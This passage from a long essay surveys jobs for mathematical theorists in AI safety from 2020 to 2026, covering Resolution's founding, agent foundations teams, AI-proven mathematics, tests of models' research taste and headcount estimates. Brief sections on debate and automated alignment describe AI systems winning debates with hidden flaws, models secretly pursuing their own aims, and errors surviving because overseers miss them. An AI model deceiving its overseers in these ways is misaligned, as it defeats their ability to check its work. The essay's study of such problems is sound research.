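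That work challenges superposition, the theory behind much of the boom. The best-known evidence for superposition was a neuron that seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of the image network that researchers first studied, but 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret in versions with the same size and training data and ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata blames the old network's design and weak tools for most of the confusion, and reports that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters.

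Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it held, the pentagons and tetrahedra that Anthropic's researchers found in toy networks would still be correct mathematics, but they would describe something that matters much less in real networks. Researchers could then study neurons directly and use AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on them. Very little of that work would need a theorist, although someone would still have to explain why training produces such tidy neurons.

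A test of neurons on safety tasks gave more modest results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's experiment had also found labelled examples hard to beat when researchers knew what they wanted to detect. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

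### An opening for professors

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic advertised a residency of six weeks to six months for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers (Anthropic 2026). Applicants did not need a background in machine learning, and Anthropic noted that many of its senior researchers had started as physicists or mathematicians. The pay was equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a resident on the lowest rate would earn about $40,000 in six weeks. Residents would also get time to study, a mentor and a computing budget.

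Anthropic reasoned that as models improve, the scarce skill is deciding which research is worth doing, and that experienced scientists often have this skill already. AFFINE's organisers made a similar argument for training theorists. But Anthropic wanted people who had already led ambitious technical work, so a recent doctorate in logic would not be enough.

The residency covers AI safety in general, not only interpretability. Hubinger is a possible mentor, so a resident could work with someone from MIRI, but residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

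## Resolution and automated mathematics in 2026

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders and members of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) founded a nonprofit intended as the first large organisation for alignment theory. They called it Sequent, but within two weeks they learned that a friend and former colleague had just launched a formal verification company with that name, so they renamed theirs Resolution. The new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to resolution of singularities, the theorem Watanabe used to determine the learning coefficient.

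Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from AISI and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from AISI, where the alignment team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme. The founders from Timaeus were Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Daniel Murfet. Murfet had given up a tenured professorship to direct Timaeus's research. More researchers from both groups followed.

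Resolution described this as joining forces and did not say whether Timaeus would continue under its own name. Timaeus lost two of its three original founders and its head of research, and its work on patterning moved with them.

### The money and the plan

In July Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Timaeus had started with less than a thousandth as much. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is, for now, Resolution's only funder. If Coefficient withdrew its funding, more theorists could lose their jobs than did when MIRI changed its mind.

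The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. An operations vacancy on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gave a target of more than 60 staff in six months, though an AI wrote the listing. Even 40 would be eight times the number of full-time researchers at ARC, but that figure includes engineers, security staff and administrators. Part of the grant will also go on AI usage and graphics processors, so its size is a poor guide to how many theorists Resolution can employ.

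Resolution's list of possible research areas covers most of the mathematical programmes that had developed separately since 2020. It puts singular learning theory and computational mechanics under learning theory, and agent foundations under game theory. Heuristic arguments, which ARC studies, have their own heading. Resolution also wants to study personas, the characters that language models take on, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work too difficult for people to check unaided. The final list depends on whom Resolution can recruit to lead each area. These research directors control their own hiring and report to Irving.

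Irving described one of the open problems in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and the honest debater has time to check ten, the chance of finding the mistake is 10%. The dishonest debater can then say that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Two AI systems could face the same problem, and Irving knows of no good solution.

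This is easy to model on paper and would be familiar to a complexity theorist. Resolution hopes for theorems showing that a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare, given enough training and data. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for networks. It wants to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to meet those assumptions more closely.

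### Why put everyone in one organisation

Resolution's founders argue that each of these areas has gaps another could fill. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training and with what data, but it can't specify which behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight might do. A proof that debate has a safe equilibrium is useless if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will exchange ideas only about six times before it arrives.

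The other reasons are more practical. AI companies now withhold some of their best models for long periods, and they may share them only with outsiders who have strong security, which a group of five cannot easily afford. Automating research also takes engineers. The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to the models, but thought safety research there had narrowed to too few approaches. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles.

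Resolution's weak point is the supply of experienced researchers. It admitted at its launch that they were already scarce and that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It hopes to compensate by publishing openly, sharing its automation tools and giving others a small part of its grant.

Resolution's salaries add to this worry. *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, an advertisement it posted in September, lists pay from $236,000 to $930,000 across five levels. The bottom of that range is higher than the top salary Simplex or Timaeus had offered that spring, and ARC's usual range ends at $400,000. A small theory group may lose its whole research direction when one senior person leaves, and a regrant doesn't replace that person.

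### Five posts in agent foundations

By early September Resolution had a five-person agent foundations team. Three of its members, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, had left MIRI in 2024. The other two were Kaarel Hänni, co-author of the mean-field theorem, and Jeremy Gillen, who announced the team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Gillen wrote that it would continue research in the spirit of MIRI's team. The new team's first projects are a theory of concepts that builds on condensation, work on trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

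Resolution has passed all three tests more clearly than any other employer of theorists since 2020. MIRI's former researchers are working on MIRI's old questions with the skills they already had. Demski, who in January was still asking for donations to cover 2027, now has an employer. But he, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had not left the field, so Resolution has given existing researchers a more secure place to work but has not yet added many new ones.

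Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. He was unsure how much AI would speed up the research. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automation might improve general AI capabilities, though his best guess was that it would not. Joining did not mean the team endorsed everything else Resolution does.

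People just finishing a doctorate are in a worse position. In June Resolution said it did not currently plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, and that this might unintentionally reduce their opportunities. It asked for ideas about postdoc-like posts for young researchers with their own agendas. Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers, but only after recruiting more experienced people. Neither of the two Resolution members with MATS profiles is an obvious mentor for a young logician. Alex Holness-Tofts lists founding organisations and field-building as his focus, and David Demitri Africa lists evaluations, training methods and interpretability.

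### A conjecture about points in the plane

Resolution's founders thought 2026 was the right time to start partly because AI models had begun to do original mathematics. Their example was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had just turned out to be false. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid of 100 by 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 19,800 pairs of points at distance one, or about two per point. Shrinking the grid so that points five spacings apart become one unit apart produces more pairs. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point can then have partners in diagonal directions as well as along its row and column, up to 12 in total. The 10,000 points now have 56,248 pairs, or about 5.6 per point. Larger grids allow distances that occur in still more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising,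 but more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of points.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs is n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The conjecture is false, so for some fixed δ > 0, arrangements with more than n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs exist at arbitrarily large n. Mathematicians had worked on the question for decades without settling it.

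AI systems went on to prove more famous results before the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Theorists used to be valuable because they could prove things others couldn't, but this no longer holds for problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

### Choosing what to prove

Someone still has to state the problem for the machine. Resolution suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the history of agent foundations supports this. A current model could presumably prove in seconds that Demski and Garrabrant's program takes the $5 bill, but the proof would not provide the definition they were missing. A machine told to prove an early version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture might have succeeded without teaching anyone anything about explanations.

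A wrong definition is dangerous because the proof that follows from it can still be valid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving and Pfau helped to write shortly before they founded Resolution, warns about this kind of problem. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether the result is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding whether its assumptions describe a real AI system is a fuzzy one, and people's judgement on such matters can be wrong in systematic ways.

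They expect this to cause trouble even if the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Models also make mistakes no human colleague would think to look for. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

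Combining results is another fuzzy task. Suppose the odds are even that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then about 10%, even though none of the papers contains an error. Bowkis and colleagues think AI-written research will have more hidden connections of this sort because the same few models will produce it.

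Other sciences usually discover such mistakes when later experiments fail. With a superintelligent system, people might not discover the mistake until they release it. Resolution accepts much of this argument and wants to check theory and experiments against each other, because its proofs will be about simplified models and can always be wrong about the real one.

### Testing a model's research judgement

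*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of this judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On their first attempt, the researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgements in which researchers were strongly confident after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%.

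The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ±10 points, so even this score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, despite being among the best models at general tasks. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, and 92 pairs are too few to rank them reliably.

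The test covers proposals for experiments, so it doesn't show whether a model can choose a good definition. A model can also score well by agreeing with researchers who share the same mistaken preferences, if they have them. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. It seems training could fix this, and they think future models could close the gap.

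*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four fields went on to publish. The models were fairly good at finding the subjects a field would work on, but rarely found the concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, with the largest gap in their chances of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that people had missed.

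### More theorists or fewer

If these results hold, AI makes a theorist with good judgement more productive. A project might need two months to find the right definition and eight to prove results about it. With instant proofs, the same person could finish six such projects a year instead of roughly one. An employer with a short, fixed list of questions would need fewer people, but one with far more questions than it can afford to study would get five times as much research for each salary and have good reason to hire.

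Alignment theory looks more like the second case, because most of the problems in *Embedded Agency* are still open. Accordingly, Resolution is recruiting theorists. Its philosophy team wants people to work out what words such as "honesty" should mean when applied to a model, and which conceptual work is safe to leave to models. Another new nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), was founded by researchers who had turned vague concepts into precise definitions in cryptography. It hopes to do the same for AI safety.

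Demand for theorists could fall, partly because of Resolution's own plans. It intends to collect data on how its best researchers make decisions, so that models can learn to make them too. If that works, the theorists it hires will have helped to automate the remaining part of their job. Organizations can also spend money on automation instead of theorists. ARC's first technical vacancy under Christiano was for an engineer to automate its research, and tokens are a large part of Resolution's budget.

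Mathematicians outside alignment have the same worry. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, fears that mathematics is in jeopardy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. Someone with that motive may find little to enjoy in choosing definitions and checking a machine's work. If many such people leave pure mathematics, more of them will compete for the same alignment posts, however demand changes.

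For now, the case that demand will rise is stronger, but mainly for people who already have a record of good judgement. Resolution says that researchers acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. Doctoral students used to get much of that experience by proving modest results their supervisors chose, and models now do this work well. Employers that hire only experienced theorists can ignore this problem for a few years. If superintelligence takes longer than Resolution expects, somebody will have to pay for young theorists to learn by doing work that a machine could do faster.

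## How many positions there were: headcounts and hiring surveys, 2022 to 2026

Job notices rarely show how many posts existed. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) tried to count them from team pages, publications and conversations with staff. The count is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. The estimate for technical research was 277 FTEs, with a range of 99 to 558. That included 15 at Anthropic, 10 at MIRI and 2 at ARC.

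Another 80 belonged to none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, people on mentorship programmes and graduate students. Many wanted to work on AI safety but had no employer, so they are poor evidence of demand. Without these 80, the total is 197.

McAleese published a new table in September 2025, listing about 620 active FTE in technical work. It includes hardly any independent researchers, so the fairer comparison is with the first count's figure of 197. By that measure, the number of posts roughly tripled in three years, though part of the increase came from adding organisations that the first count had missed.

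### Three ways to add up one table

The 2025 table lists MIRI with 10 FTE in agent foundations and a closing date of 2024. Whether other employers had replaced those 10 FTE by 2025 depends on which rows you count.

The ten groups classed as interpretability had 122 FTE in total, about 12 times as many as MIRI. Anthropic had 40 and Goodfire 29, and the rest were mostly small start-ups, nonprofits and university laboratories. The total is the relevant figure for a mathematician willing to do any technical work on neural networks.

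The three groups that relied most on mathematics were far smaller. Timaeus had 8 FTE, ARC 4 and Simplex 2, for a total of 14, or 1.4 times the number of posts at MIRI. This total overstates the number of jobs for theorists, since Timaeus and Simplex also needed people to write code and run experiments.

Agent foundations had 8 FTE left, with 5 at Dovetail, 2 at CORAL (which pursues Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents) and 1 at Orthogonal. CORAL dates from 2017, so at most 6 of the 8 were new, too few to replace MIRI's 10.

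Theory also became a smaller share of the field. MIRI and ARC had 12 of the 197 employed researchers in 2022, or 6%. In 2025 the three mathematical groups and the three in agent foundations had 22 of 620, or less than 4%.

### What the table gets wrong

McAleese gave each organisation a single label, so the interpretability figure of 122 is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. It includes all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers, even people such as Evan Hubinger, whose team does not work on interpretability. It omits Neel Nanda's interpretability team because McAleese put all 30 of Google DeepMind's researchers under miscellaneous research.

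Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, appears in two rows, one with 10 FTE and one with 40. McAleese agreed to remove one of them. Removing it lowers the overall total but doesn't change any of the sums above.

The individual figures are rough too. McAleese called them intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The table lists Timaeus at 8 FTE, but seven months later Timaeus reported a team of about 20. Some of the difference may be growth, but an error of even two or three people is large in a category of 14.

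An academic objected that the table really measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Conference papers support this objection. At three leading machine learning conferences in 2019, five of the nine papers on AI safety had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth in published research therefore came from people a list of safety organisations would tend to miss, and some of them are presumably mathematicians in university departments.

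Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up between the two versions, and inferred that the true total for 2025 might also be 50 to 100% higher than the latest estimate, or between 930 and 1,240. McAleese replied that some of the revisions came from a change in method. The newer version assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Because of this assumption, the table cannot show when posts appeared, or whether MIRI's team had already shrunk before it closed.

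No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, but the estimate doesn't separate theorists from the rest.

### Counting by topic

Shallow Review's 2025 survey sorted researchers by topic instead of employer and gave a headcount range for most topics. The topics match the three mathematical groups closely enough to compare, though not exactly.

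| Topic | Main group | McAleese, 2025 (group only) | Shallow Review, 2025 (whole topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How structure forms during training | Timaeus | 8 | 10–50 |
| The geometry of representations | Simplex | 2 | 10–50 |
| Heuristic arguments | ARC | 4 | 1–10 |
| Total | | 14 | 21–110 |

The topic figures are higher partly because they include academics. They are also very uncertain, since the top of the combined range is five times the bottom. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

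They gave no estimate for agent foundations as a whole. Leaving out heuristic arguments, seven other theory topics had estimates, including 3 FTE for Kosoy's programme and 1 to 10 each for natural abstractions and research on agents that modify themselves. The seven estimates add up to between 13 and 63, but the sum counts some people twice, such as Wentworth and David Lorell, who appear under two topics.

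A range of 1 to 10 is too wide to establish the size of a very small group. The 2024 edition originally gave that range for Alex Altair's group, Dovetail. Altair replied that the average for the year was 2. McAleese's figure for the group was 5.

Earlier editions at least show the direction of change. The 2023 edition estimated about 80 FTE in ambitious mechanistic interpretability, 2 in Kosoy's programme and perhaps 2 in natural abstractions. Its editor suspected, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". By 2025 the range for reverse engineering alone was 100 to 200, and Kosoy's programme had gained one person.

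Grants followed a similar pattern. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. ARC had $1.7 million, Timaeus about $700,000 and Simplex $74,000, a total of roughly $2.5 million. Kosoy's programme had $123,000, Dovetail $60,000 and Orthogonal's main project $55,000. These last three totalled $238,000, about a tenth of what the first three had, and less than two annual salaries at the bottom of the range ARC advertised in 2023. The figures leave out private donations, so the real gap could be smaller.

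The same conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2026, according to a language model's classification. Of these, 657 were about interpretability and 27 about agent foundations. Researchers in agent foundations often publish on forums instead, so the two fields differed less in total output than this ratio of 24 to 1 suggests. Interpretability would still have been the safer choice for a university mathematician who needed conference papers for promotion.

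### What employers told MATS

In 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, MATS asked whom employers would hire next, which counts of existing staff do not show. It sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop original ideas that link theory with experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within a programme that someone else has set up. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part, but contribute most by managing people and projects. MATS gave Paul Christiano and Hubinger as examples of Connectors, and Nanda and Chris Olah as examples of Iterators.

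AI companies mostly wanted Iterators because they had long lists of experiments waiting. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also mostly wanted Iterators, because a small organisation typically exists to carry out one Connector's idea and has little use for a second Connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff were keenest on Amplifiers. Even people who funded independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to a stream of new ones.

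One of the interviewers later said a typical request was for 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Connectors would fill 2 or 3% of those new posts.

A theorist of the kind MIRI employed does not fit any of the three types well. Marta, the invented logician, works as an Iterator in her interpretability job, and would be a Connector if she designed experiments to test her own ideas about formal proofs. If she only proved theorems about agents, she would fit none of the types, because Connectors also run experiments. According to the report, there were few openings for theory that did not start from current or foreseeable AI systems.

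One reader reasonably objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The founders of Timaeus and Simplex used grants to create their own jobs, and a survey of employers would not have predicted those jobs. MATS had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. But founding an organisation requires money and a willingness to manage people, and many good mathematicians have neither.

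The survey also affected who could enter the field, because it led MATS to conclude that it should favour Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs, when choosing participants. MATS still wanted to support Connectors, but thought they needed something more like a residency than a training course. A mathematician whose ideas would take two years to mature was therefore a riskier choice for MATS as well as for employers.

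### The forecast for Connectors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. In 2024, predictions about future needs had shown no consistent trend.

In a comment on the report, its author wrote that AI companies were already looking for a mixture of the two types, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste", meaning an ability to choose promising questions without much guidance. The author added that the 2024 types were still sound, but MATS had not formally checked how well its earlier findings had held up.

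Connectors can become more valuable without more vacancies opening for them. Suppose a team has one Connector and ten Iterators, and AI agents replace seven of the Iterators. The Connector's share of the team rises from 9% to 25%, although nobody has hired another Connector. One reader of the report worried that the predicted jobs might never appear.

MATS also found that a shortage of senior people to supervise beginners was a more immediate obstacle. Organisations looked for applicants who could work almost independently from the start, and relied mainly on their own experience of working with someone or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. They gave little weight to letters from academics because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". An algebraist with excellent references from an algebra department would therefore start at a disadvantage.

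Fellowships can provide the missing recommendation, but they are also competitive. As of spring 2026, AI safety research fellowships expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish that year, three to four times the number of technical posts that McAleese had counted in 2025, most of which were already filled. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. People often apply to several programmes and sometimes complete more than one, so there are fewer individuals than these figures suggest. The figures also cover every kind of research, and mathematicians are probably a small minority.

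### Posts lost and gained

These sources allow a rough estimate of how many posts for theorists disappeared after 2020 and how many had appeared by late 2026. The estimate includes posts in which an employer pays someone mainly to prove theorems, build mathematical models or find definitions, but not fellowships or personal grants.

The low estimate of positions lost is 5, the bottom of McAleese's 2022 range for the number of technical researchers at MIRI. The high estimate is 17, the largest research team MIRI hoped to have when it was expanding in 2016. This includes posts that never existed but might have if MIRI had kept growing. It is probably too high, because it also includes some machine-learning posts.

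The low figures for the gains include only positions that seem to be mainly theoretical. The high figures also include positions for scientists who use a lot of mathematics but spend much of their time on experiments.

| Employer | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5 | 5 | Full-time researchers in autumn 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 5 | 10 | Shallow Review's 2025 range for proofs that a safety method works given enough resources |
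| Resolution's agent foundations team | 5 | 5 | Members in September 2026 |
| Timaeus | 2 | 13 | One-ninth or two-thirds of about 20 staff in April 2026 |
| Simplex | 0 | 7 | Authors with a Simplex affiliation on its February 2026 paper |
| PrincInt | 1 | 6 | The head of its learning theory team, or its authors on the renormalisation paper |
| Dovetail | 2 | 5 | Altair's figure and McAleese's |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 1 | McAleese's figure, which may be out of date |
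| Total | 20 | 52 | |

The fractions for Timaeus come from its job notices, in which about one post in nine was mainly for proving theorems and two in three were not for engineers. The table leaves out everyone at Resolution except its agent foundations team, so that nobody who moved there from Timaeus or the AI Security Institute is counted twice. It also leaves out Resolution's staffing target, which is only a plan, and the postdocs in Toronto and other university posts, for which there is no good total.

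Theorists had a net gain of 3 posts using the low figure for gains and the high one for losses, and 47 using the most favourable figures. The lower result is easier to defend, because much of the work behind the higher one would not suit someone who disliked programming. But the gain of 3 would disappear if the AI Security Institute had only one or two real theorists instead of five.

Some of these posts may have gone to people MIRI would have wanted to hire. Shallow Review lists Martín Soto, who worked on updateless decisions as a PIBBSS fellow, among the researchers on the AI Security Institute's topic. That topic is closer to complexity theory and game theory than to his earlier project.

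The result is worse for anyone who wanted to keep working on agents. Only posts at Resolution's team, Dovetail and Orthogonal count, for a total of 7 to 11. Since 5 to 17 posts were lost, the net change was between a loss of 10 and a gain of 6. Without Resolution, there were only 2 to 6 new posts, so until the summer of 2026 the net change for theorists of agency was between a loss of 15 and a gain of 1.
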